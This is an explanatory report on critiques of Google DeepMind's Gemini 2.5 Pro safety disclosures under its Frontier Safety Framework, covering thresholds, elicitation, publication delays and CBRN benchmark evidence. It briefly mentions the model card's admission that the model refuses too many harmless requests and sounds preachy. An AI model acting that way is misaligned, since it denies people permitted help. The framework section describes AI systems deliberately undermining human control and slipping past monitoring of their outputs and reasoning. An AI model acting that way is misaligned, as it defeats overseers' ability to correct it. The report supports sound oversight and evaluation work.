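# Critiques of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 model cards against its Frontier Safety Framework

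## What is Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and what would show that a model is below its limits?

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public on 25 March 2025, is an AI model that works with text, images, audio, video and computer code. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, tests its strongest models under its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. In it, Google describes abilities it considers dangerous enough to need extra protections, such as giving real help with building a biological weapon, and explains how it plans to detect when a model is close to having them.

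Google published no safety report alongside the release. The first model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, came three weeks later, on 16 April, and contained no results under the framework. In a later version of the card, Google reported that the model had reached none of the framework's danger levels but had set off an early warning in one area, help with cyberattacks. At first, journalists and campaigners complained that the report was missing. Later, researchers complained that Google had published test scores and a conclusion without saying which scores would have changed that conclusion. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what Google had committed to do and what a test score can prove about a model.

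### Two versions of the framework

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes how Google identifies capabilities that could lead to severe harm, tests its models often enough to have notice before one acquires them, and applies protections when tests show that a model is getting close. Version 1.0 covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and "autonomy", meaning models that could acquire money and computers and keep copies of themselves running.

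Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025 and was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro; Google DeepMind has since replaced it with versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026). In version 2.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the risk areas are these:

- CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model helps someone prepare or carry out an attack with such weapons.
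- Cybersecurity: a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack.
- Machine learning research and development: someone uses a model to speed up AI progress itself, and so gets hold of other powerful models before anyone has made them safe.
- Deceptive alignment: an AI system deliberately undermines human control over it. Google takes no position on how likely this is and calls its treatment exploratory.

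Autonomy no longer has its own heading because Google judged that the deceptive alignment section covered most of the serious risk. The whole document is a statement of intentions, phrased mostly with "intend", "aim" and "may". Google also warns that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### Critical capability levels

Google's framework uses critical capability levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could contribute to a disaster, then determines the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Several CCLs have "uplift" in their names, meaning how much a model helps a person do something compared with not having it. Seven CCLs are relevant to Gemini 2.5.

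| Level | What a model at this level could do | Google's point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Uplift 1 | Help a poorly resourced person or group with scientific procedures so much that their ability to cause mass casualties rises substantially | The same people without generative AI |
| Cyber Autonomy 1 | Cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations drastically, for instance by running them without a human | None stated |
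| Cyber Uplift 1 | Help with high-impact attacks, such as those on national infrastructure, so much that they take a tenth of the resources or less | AI technology and tools of 2024 |
| Machine Learning R&D Uplift 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its pace | The pace of 2020–2024 |
| Machine Learning R&D Autonomy 1 | Do the entire work of AI research and development at a competitive cost | Human researchers who use AI tools |
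| Instrumental Reasoning 1 | Understand its own situation and slip past basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out serious damage to human control | No extra safeguards |
| Instrumental Reasoning 2 | The same, even while someone monitors its outputs and written reasoning | Monitoring in place |

Each of these levels describes an effect in the world, usually a difference between two situations, rather than a test score. No test directly measures whether an attack on a power grid has become ten times cheaper, for example, so Google has to use tests of narrower skills to infer whether a model has reached a level. Most of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns that inference.

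The burden of proof also varies by risk area. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning 1 if Google "cannot rule out" that it would undermine human control, so doubt is enough. The weapons and hacking levels use the phrase "can be used to", so on a literal reading doubt alone is not enough for a model to reach them.

### Alert thresholds and response plans

Google runs early warning evaluations to get notice before a model reaches a CCL. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, a test result that indicates a model may reach the CCL before Google next runs the tests. In the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google described these thresholds as internal and "set significantly below the actual CCLs". If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the CCL either. It calls this premise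 about smooth progress a continuity assumption.

A model can therefore cross the alert threshold and still fall short of the CCL. Google placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in that position for Cyber Uplift 1. This makes the verdict that the model is below the CCL harder to defend, because the full safety margin is no longer there and somebody has to judge how much of it is left.

Under version 2.0, Google makes that judgement itself, consulting internal and external experts "as needed", and writes a response plan. A corporate body such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews and approves the plan. For a model far from the CCL, more testing may be enough. For a closer one, Google can protect the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) against theft, or use training and filters to guard against misuse. If the available protections look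 inadequate, the plan "may involve" holding back release or further development. Version 1.0 was firmer. In it, Google said that when a model got ahead of its protections, it "would" either pause or add protocols, such as more precise tests, to keep an unprotected model from reaching a CCL.

If a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. A governance body must find that argument adequate before "general availability", Google's term for public release meant for production use and without significant restrictions. Google labelled the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "Experimental" and the May release "Preview", so it is unclear whether these requirements would have applied to either release had the model reached a CCL.

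The testing rules also loosened between versions. In 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power, model size, data and better algorithms. It also aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a model. In version 2.0, Google says it intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", without giving an interval, and to test any model that might represent an exceptional jump in ability. Neither version requires Google to run these tests on every new model before public release.

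### What a test score can rule out

A rule-out criterion is a test result, set in advance, that separates models that lack a dangerous capability from models that may have it. Without one, readers can't tell whether a score is reassuring. For example, a hypothetical developer might report that its model scored 60 out of 100 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and conclude that the model could not help anyone make a weapon. The score would give that conclusion some support if the threshold for concern were 80, but the model would already have exceeded a threshold of 50. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a developer who already knew the score could choose a threshold just above it.

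Such criteria have since become part of a reporting standard. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its items include stating which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and what evidence would falsify the developer's overall conclusion. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the checklist to grade three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave concrete falsification conditions. All three reports predate the checklist, which grades how developers report their tests rather than how good the tests are. Google's omission was not unusual, even among the industry's more forthcoming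 companies.

Reed and colleagues suggest human experts' scores as a natural threshold, since it is reassuring if a model does worse than specialists at a skill a weapon-maker needs. Even with that threshold, the exact form of the test matters. Their example is a virology test that OpenAI gave to o3 and its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% when they had to pick one right answer. When SecureBio, which made the test, later required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer who had promised to raise the alarm at any improvement over the previous model would have done so only on the harder version.

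A low score is informative only if the test covers something the harmful act requires. In the May card, Google describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice weapons questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for severe harm, so a low score is reassuring even though a high score proves little. Similarly, Google writes that poor results on its older hacking exercises rule out the ability to fully automate an attack (Cyber Autonomy 1), but they cannot rule out Cyber Uplift 1, because a model might still speed up human attackers at stages the exercises leave out.

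This kind of reassurance therefore stops working as models improve, because once a model succeeds at the necessary steps, the developer needs another argument. Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4 and switched on its third tier of protections, ASL-3, which is designed for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use CBRN weapons. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote its reason: "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, but it treated being unable to rule out the danger as sufficient reason to act.

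### Why weak elicitation makes a rule-out unsafe

A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model did its best. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability. Suppose the developer in the invented example had set the alarm at 80 and got its score of 60 by asking each question once, with no tools. Another team gives the same model a search engine and ten attempts per question, and it scores 85. The first team's rule-out was wrong because its low score partly reflected how little it had done to elicit the model's ability.

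In a note to the hacking results in its May card, Google says the performance of an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had risen "significantly" since it was first reported, probably because of later training and better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Google does not separate the two causes, so readers can't tell from the note how much scaffolding alone adds. The rise does show that a published score can go out of date while the model keeps its name.

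Safeguards can also lower the score. If the developer tests a version that refuses dangerous questions, the refusals reduce its score, but a determined user may later find a way around them. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, a reader who sees only a low number may be unable to tell whether it reflects the model's ability, weak elicitation, or safeguards that nobody tried hard enough to break. These errors nearly always make a model look safer than it is, because poor testing seldom overstates what a model can do.

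Google accepts that its tests should not underestimate its models. In version 1.0 of the framework, it said it was working on elicitation to avoid this. In version 2.0, it "seeks" to equip the models with suitable scaffolding, so that the tests also reflect the systems people will probably build. It is harder to establish how well Google succeeds. Reed and colleagues graded three reports and found full details of elicitation in none of them. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman claimed in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all under-eliciting their models, and sharing too little for outsiders to tell how badly.

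### Three gaps that critics run together

Complaints about safety reports often combine faults that have different remedies. A developer may publish no results, as Google did in the three weeks after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the remedy is to publish them. It may publish a score of 60 without the threshold, so readers can't interpret the score. Or it may publish both the score and a threshold of 80 without giving a reason for setting the threshold there. Readers then know that the model scored below the threshold, but have no grounds for believing that a model scoring 79 would be harmless. This last fault is the hardest to repair, because the developer needs an argument that connects test scores to harm.

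By 9 May 2025 Google had published the missing results but not the values of its alert thresholds, so outsiders could hardly examine its reasons for setting them where it did. Stein-Perlman's main objection to all three companies is that they usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, should count as evidence of safety.

Developers have a reason to withhold some details of a weapons test, since these might help someone misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the developer show the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. That reason is weak for the pass mark alone, since publishing it would give an attacker almost no help.

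### What Google had promised to publish

Version 2.0 does not require Google to publish its test results. Its disclosure clause applies only when a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". In that case, Google "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities, possibly including evaluation results and safeguard plans, and it may consider telling other outside organisations. Google could therefore publish nothing about a model below every CCL and still comply with the framework. The promises that critics cited against Google come from outside the framework.

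In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the companies' safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities as far as it is responsible to disclose them. Models are within scope if they are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text illustrates with examples including GPT-4 and Google's own PaLM 2. Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on common benchmarks, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged in the *Fortune* article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model was almost certainly covered. However, the text sets no deadline, so whether a report published several weeks after the model's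 release breaks the promise depends on how one reads the word "for" in the commitment.

The other promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, including Google. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. Google had released version 1.0 of its framework four days before the Seoul summit and released version 2.0 the week before the Paris one, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted.

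Several of the numbered clauses bear on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under clause I, companies assess a model's risks at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system", which is firmer than anything in Google's own framework. Clause II asks for "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon", meaning the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. A note adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", without specifying who should be able to do so. A developer that keeps its test thresholds internal would fall short if this means the public, but perhaps not if it means the company and its government. Clause VII calls for public transparency about all of this, except for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

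Under clause VIII, companies are to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. External actors also include academics, civil society groups and the general public. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a campaign document, relies on clauses I and VIII, but it shortens clause I. It says companies should consider results from "external evaluations as appropriate", while the original says "internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The full wording gives Google more room to rely on its own testers. Clause VIII is stricter, because a company that involves no government in its testing can comply only by saying so.

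## What did Google publish about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "Experimental" in March 2025, as "Preview" in April, and for general availability in June. It also published the model's safety documents in stages and revised some of them. People who count from different releases therefore disagree about how late the documents were. The table counts from 25 March, the first day the public could use the model.

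| Date (2025) | What Google released | Days since first public access | What it disclosed about its framework tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, as "Experimental" (03-25) | 0 | Nothing |
| 16 April | First model card, 7 pages | 22 | One line, no results |
| 28 April (probable) | Updated card | 34 | First results |
| 9 May | Updated card, 17 pages, now covering the 05-06 version too | 45 | Results, some of them corrected |
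| 17 June | Technical report, and general availability | 84 | Results for versions up to 06-05 |
| 27 June | Card for the generally available model | 94 | Referral to the technical report for details |

### Three weeks without a card

On launch day, people could use the model through Google AI Studio, a free website for trying Google's models, and Gemini Advanced, the paid tier of its chatbot app, according to Promptfoo's *Model Security & Safety Evaluation* (2025). PauseAI says anyone could use the model for free from that day.

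The newsletter Transformer published the first criticism within days, calling the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointing out that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement. It argued that because no law required Google to test the model, public reports were the only way to hold the company to good practice, and that without one, outsiders could not tell whether it had run any safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than those models, as Google's benchmark scores suggested, the public had reason to ask whether it was close to being able to do so too. The newsletter conceded that OpenAI had also released Deep Research before publishing its safety report.

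On 2 April a Google spokesperson told *Fortune* that the model had gone through "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". Development evaluations are the checks a team runs during and after training. In assurance evaluations, staff outside that team test matters such as how often a model breaks the company's content rules. The spokesperson did not mention tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. The next day, according to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the model an "experimental" release.

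A week later, Google still had not published the card, and Nolan and Kahn reported objections from two specialists. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the delays by Google and other labs "particularly disappointing" because the companies had made these commitments voluntarily. If they could not keep even voluntary commitments, he said, they were releasing models too quickly, and lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies could not avoid.

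Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared AI with cars and planes, which nobody would bring to market first and check for safety later. An aviation regulator sees the safety evidence for a new aircraft before it launches, but nobody outside Google had a duty to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could answer that it had tested the model first and was only late in writing up the results, but without an independent review before the launch, the public had only the company's word for this.

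### The card of 16 April

The card that Google published on 16 April is seven pages long and mostly describes the model and its performance. One page compares the model with five rivals on twelve ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. On safety, Google lists the kinds of testing it did, including red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. It gives five numbers, all from automated tests of content rules, tone and obedience to instructions, each given as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main safety weaknesses it admits are that the model refuses too many harmless requests and can sound "preachy" when it does.

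Bankston called this documentation "meager" and said it told "a troubling story of a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency", Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported the next day in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He saw two possible reasons for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, and might still not have finished them, or it might have a new policy of withholding results until a model is available to all users.

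He also objected to Google's plan to publish a full technical report only "once per model family". Developers often train a model further for a particular use, such as coding or cybersecurity, and the adapted version can behave very differently from the original. He warned that if Google reported only once, readers might never see separate results for the adapted versions.

*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) cites two other critics. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that such a sparse document, published weeks after the launch, made it impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, was more concerned with how rarely Google reported. Its last results on dangerous capabilities dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced that February.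 Google had also not yet issued a report for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model announced the week before, though a spokesperson said one was "coming soon". Woodside hoped this meant that Google would begin to publish more often and include tests of unreleased models.

If Woodside's account is right, Google had gone about ten months without publishing a dangerous-capability result while it moved from Gemini 1.5 through 2.0 to 2.5, so the lapse was not limited to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

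### Did the first card mention the framework?

Gülen reports that Wildeford and Woodside were disappointed to find no mention of the Frontier Safety Framework in the model card. However, a copy of the card that a website stored on 19 April lists "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" as one of six items under Google's approach to testing, with a link to version 2.0 of the framework.

It seems more likely that the line was in the card from the start, and that the two critics overlooked it or did not think a single bullet point worth counting. The copy still has the original publication date on its cover, and Google changed that date when it revised the card in May and again in June. But the copy dates from the day after Gülen's article, so Google may have added the line in an unannounced edit during the first three days, after the critics had read the card. A copy from 16 or 17 April would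 show whether it did.

The answer makes little difference to the objection. If the line was there, Google had claimed to have run its most important safety tests but reported no results from them, though it did report five figures on tone and content rules. The charge is best stated today as "no framework results", which is accurate on either explanation.

### When the first framework results appeared

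PauseAI's timeline records that Google updated the card on 28 April and referred for the first time to "third party external testers". The campaigners focused on the outside testers and did not comment on test results. But in the 9 May card, the phrase appears in the account of the weapons tests, which is part of the framework section. Google also corrects its earlier figures for the AI research tests in that card, so a version with results must have been public before 9 May. The 28 April update is the most likely one, which would put the first framework results 34 days after the release and 12 days after the first card.

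By 9 May Google had added a ten-page framework section, while the first seven pages cover much the same ground as the April card. In the new section Google describes its tests in each risk area, gives a verdict for each critical capability level (CCL), and reports the early warning for Cyber Uplift 1. Google still names excessive refusals and tone as the model's main safety limitations, even though it reports the cyber warning in the same document.

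Between April and May, Google also removed a promise of separate, regular reports on dangerous capabilities, including one "coming soon", and a phrase about timing that bears on whether Google had tested the model before releasing it.

The figures on ordinary content safety also changed, although they described the same model. Google explains in a footnote to the May card that it renamed "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". Each figure below is a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the first three tests, a fall means the model broke the rules less often.

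| Automated test | Figure on 16 April | Figure on 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking in text | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Rule-breaking in several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% |
| Rule-breaking in answers about images | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6% | +4.3% |

The improvement in following instructions shrank to about a third of its first value and the improvement with images to about a fifth, while the improvement on text almost doubled. Google says that it calculated the later figures with "new and improved evaluations" and that readers cannot compare them directly with those in earlier cards. That is a reasonable explanation, but a reader who relied on the April table would have had a mistaken idea of the model's safety on images. Google didn't give the underlying rates in either card, so readers can tell that the model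 broke rules less often than its predecessor, but not how often.

### Did Google run the framework tests before the release?

Google has given evidence both for and against Bankston's first suspicion, that the tests were unfinished. In the April card, it wrote that a range of evaluations "were held prior to release" and included the framework tests in the list that follows. The plain reading is that Google tested the model for dangerous capabilities before letting anyone use it.

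The sentence is less clear about which release it refers to. The April card describes the "Preview", which PauseAI dates to 16 April, but Google had already released the same model on 25 March under another name. Tests that Google finished in the first week of April would have come after the March release but before the April one.

The May card no longer includes the words "prior to release". Google writes that it conducted the evaluations "to help improve the model and inform decision-making", and it mentions the framework tests in a separate sentence, without a date. It also explains that it had expected the model to be safe because its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, gave it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. Google would have needed this argument less if it had already had complete results for 2.5 on 25 March.

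Google says in both model cards that its Responsibility and Safety Council made the release decisions after reviewing early ethics and safety assessments and data from the assurance evaluations. It does not say that the council saw Frontier Safety Framework results. Its 2 April statement also mentioned only the development and assurance evaluations.

None of this proves that Google ran the framework tests late. It may have finished them in March and spent the following weeks writing them up and getting the text approved, and changes of wording between two versions of a card can be accidental. Giving the date of the tests would settle the question, but Google has not done so. The only evidence outsiders have that Google checked this model for dangerous capabilities before the public could use it is one ambiguous sentence, which Google later removed.

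Bankston's second suspicion, that Google had a policy of withholding results until the full launch, was at least partly wrong. Google published framework results in late April or early May, several weeks before general availability. By then the complaints had been in the press for a month, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google had always planned to publish at that point.

### The June report and the outside testers

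The technical report Google had promised, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June on its first page. In it, Google describes the final model as the one "which went to GA" (general availability) and applies its safety verdict to versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro "up to version 06-17". The report and the full release therefore came out together.

Google published its longer technical report twelve weeks after the first public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro but on time for the full version, as it had announced in April. The June dates do not support Nolan (2025), who wrote in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google appeared to provide this report "in late June, months after the full version was released". The late June document was a new edition of the shorter card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), updated on 27 June, in which Google recommends the technical report to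 readers who want more detail.

The report also contains Google's first real description of testing by outsiders. Google paid a small number of independent groups to test the model for "a number of weeks". They had black-box access, so they could send the model requests and read its replies but could not examine its inner workings. They could turn down or switch off the safety filters, as any user of AI Studio could. Google told them to devise their own methods, and their tests covered autonomous behaviour, cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and harms to society, such as radicalisation. Google's own specialists then rated how serious the findings were and noted whether any of them crossed a CCL.

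These groups tested the 05-06 version, and Google says they did not test the final model. Google released the 05-06 version six weeks after the first one, so their findings could not have informed the decision to release the model in March. Google may also have used outside testers on the March version, since it already mentioned "third party external testers" at the end of April, but it has not described any such work.

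Later in June, after the technical report was out, PauseAI accused Google of breaking clauses I and VIII of the Seoul commitments. It said Google had violated the spirit of clause I, on assessing risks before deployment, because the first report came "almost a month" after public access (actually 22 days) and left out external testing. It said Google had explicitly violated clause VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders, because the company had not stated whether governments took part, even when reporters asked. By then Google had explained at some length how civil society groups and commercial firms took part, without naming them, but it had still not said whether any government did, so the clause VIII accusation still held.

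### The lawmakers' letter and the question of government testing

According to its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI called a protest for Monday 30 June and expected it to be its biggest so far, with more than 100 people. At the end of August it published an open letter to Google DeepMind signed by 60 UK lawmakers. One signatory, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of "a dangerous race" among developers if companies such as Google felt free to ignore their pledges.

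As Nolan reports, the signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected to the delay and to a "minimal" model card without "any substantive detail about external evaluations". They also complained that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had taken part. The criticism of the card is accurate for the April version but not for everything Google had published by August, because the technical report has a section of about three pages on external testing.

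The letter contains three requests:

- Google should define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible.
- It should publish safety evaluation reports on a set timetable for all future releases.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent organisations that tested the model, and give the exact dates of their testing.

The first two requests address gaps in the earlier promises, which do not specify whether an experimental release counts as deployment or how soon a report must follow. A company that accepted both could no longer defend a late report by calling the model experimental.

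Google replied on 29 August, the day of Nolan's article. A spokesperson said that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The spokesperson also said that outside testers, including the UK institute, took part in the "rigorous safety checks" on its models, including Gemini 2.5. In April, Nolan and Kahn had asked Google whether it had submitted the model to the UK institute or the US AI Safety Institute, and the company had not answered. It had given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK institute. Google named the UK institute as a tester of Gemini 2.5 in a reply to a journalist, about five months after the model's first release and after 60 politicians had complained.

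Google's reply omits the dates that the signatories had asked for. "Gemini 2.5" is also the name of a family of models with several versions, so the institute may have tested the March version before its release, or a later version in the summer. Google wrote in its June report that its outside testers "included civil society and commercial organizations", and a government institute is neither. The institute may have worked under a separate arrangement that Google chose not to describe, or it may have tested the model after the report came out. Google did not mention the US institute in the reply or in its June description of outside testing.

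On clause VIII, Google told the public only when pressed that a government took part, and it has not said how. PauseAI's June accusation was fair at the time, and the August statement addresses part of it.

### How far the "experimental" defence goes

The best case for Google is that developers release unfinished models early to learn how people use them, and then change them. Google replaced the March version in May and again in June, so a long report on the first version would soon have described a model that Google no longer offered. The company's promises also leave room for a later report. The White House text has no deadline, and the safety case in Google's own framework is due before general availability, which came in June.

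In mid-April Google was offering the preview through AI Studio and Google Labs, its site for trying out new products, "with some limitations" on what users could do, according to Kahn and Nolan. But they also reported that Google was making the model widely available to American college students.

The number of people who used 2.5 Pro during its experimental phase is unclear. In its June report, Google says that the Gemini app has 400 million users and that its latest models serve them. It does not say how many of them used 2.5 Pro, and the figure dates from after the experimental phase. For scale, one per cent of those users would be four million people. Google did not restrict the model to chosen testers in March, so someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could open an account like everyone else, and the "experimental" label would not have made the model any less useful to that person.

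Google also changed the label from "experimental" to "Preview" without changing the model. The April card has "Preview" on its cover, but Google ran the card's benchmark tests on the experimental model from March, and it stated in a May footnote that the two are the same. So a switch from an unfinished model to a finished one cannot explain why Google was able to publish a card on 16 April. Google also used its tests of the experimental version as evidence about later ones, so that version was settled enough to report on. In the May card, Google reasons that the 05-06 version was unlikely to reach a CCL outside cybersecurity because the 03-25 version had stayed below the alert thresholds in those areas.

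OpenAI also relied on a label when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in the same month. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models scored higher on many benchmarks. Google could not have made that argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as the benchmark leader. It had to argue instead that the release was at an early stage, but the White House commitment makes no exception for early releases.

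The defence is therefore a fair reason to postpone the long technical report until June, when the model had stopped changing, but not to release the model publicly without a short summary of the dangerous-capability tests, if Google had already run them. It also doesn't apply to the card of 16 April. Google had dropped the "experimental" label by then, but it still left the framework results out of the card, probably for another 12 days.

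## Did the biological, chemical and nuclear tests support Google's conclusion?

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached CBRN Uplift 1, the level at which a model would substantially increase a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties. It gave its reasons in nearly the same words in the model card of May 2025 and the technical report of June. It relied on two kinds of internal test. The first was multiple-choice benchmarks, whose scores outsiders can compare with those of other models and of people. For the second, experts assessed the model's answers to open-ended questions, but Google published little about those assessments beyond their outcome.

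### The multiple-choice questions

In both documents, Google reports results on six sets of questions from three outside benchmarks. Ho and Berg, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, examined how closely each benchmark resembles the problems a weapon-maker would face.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Ho and Berg's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| VMQA, an early version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test | Find out why a virology procedure failed, often from text and images, and pick the one right answer | The most informative of the three, because it tests practical know-how that is hard to find online |
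| Three parts of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench: ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and SeqQA | Spot an error that the test's makers planted in a published procedure, plan cloning experiments, and work with genetic sequences | A test of general biology skills, and an attacker could simply look up the correct procedure |
| The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP): 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions | Recall hazardous knowledge | Often close to a science quiz |

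Google ran each test 100 times and shuffled the answer options, because a model's answers vary between runs and can depend on the order of the options. It shows the average scores in a chart, next to those of earlier Gemini models, but gives no figures in the text. There it says only that scores have tended to rise with each generation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best earlier model on every benchmark by a statistically significant margin. Readers therefore can't tell whether any of the models did well enough to cause concern.

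Google says these questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for making a weapon, so the tests are useful mainly when a model fails them. A novice relying on a model that passes still has to obtain materials, do the work by hand and avoid attention, and the tests don't measure any of that.

### How the scores compare with human experts

How useful the benchmarks are therefore depends on how high Gemini 2.5 Pro scored, and comparing it with earlier Gemini models is a poor way to judge that. In October 2025 Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart, adding human experts' scores from published studies of the same benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests. On the other three, the difference was plausibly within the margin of error.

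Reed and colleagues suggest using experts' scores as the threshold for ruling out danger, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not score clearly below the experts on any of the six tests.

The comparison is shaky for the virology questions. The experts had to pick every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored lower in the harder format, and Gemini probably would have too. The two versions also used slightly different sets of questions. But according to Ho and Berg, expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% in the harder format on questions in their own specialities, so a model could get most of the questions wrong and still outscore the experts a novice would want help from.

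Gemini also scored around or above expert level on the five tests other than the virology test, but those five are weaker evidence. Ho and Berg consider both LAB-Bench and WMDP largely "saturated", meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that the tests can hardly distinguish between them. Anthropic had reached the same view of its own LAB-Bench tests, stating for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it no longer considered them "a valid rule-out evaluation" (quoted in a footnote to Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*). Google used three parts of LAB-Bench for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not comment on whether they could still rule anything out.

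Ho and Berg call high scores on these tests "highly ambiguous" and doubt that multiple-choice results can show whether a model would give real help with a weapon. They make a partial exception for the virology test, where they think beating experts lends some credibility to the worry that a model is dangerous. But Gemini's comparison with experts is least reliable on that test, so the most relevant benchmark left the question open in 2025. SecureBio has since reported that a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the first it had evaluated to outscore every human expert who took the test.

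So by June 2025, the benchmarks could not support Google's conclusion, though they did not refute it either. Google does not claim that they support it, and it mentions no benchmark score in the passage explaining its conclusion.

### Google's reasons for its verdict

Google gives three reasons for placing the model below the critical capability level (CCL). The model's help was only "incremental" compared with searching the web. Many of the answers that testers saw were already available from Gemini 2.0. And the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", the steps at which an attempt to make a weapon is most likely to fail.

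The comparison with Gemini 2.0 gives little support to Google's conclusion. In a footnote to the May card, Google defines this CCL by comparison with people who use no generative AI. The comparison with 2.0 therefore matters only if 2.0 was itself far below the level. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one could report a small increase every time while the total help kept growing.

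The comparison with web searches is much closer to the one the CCL requires, but Google did not measure the difference. To do so, it would have had to give some people the model and others only a search engine, and compare how far each group got. Ho and Berg found that Anthropic was the only company to state explicitly that it had run such a trial on its current leading model, and that trial was text-based, with no laboratory work. Google's description of the help as "incremental" is based on its experts' estimate of how much the answers would help someone.

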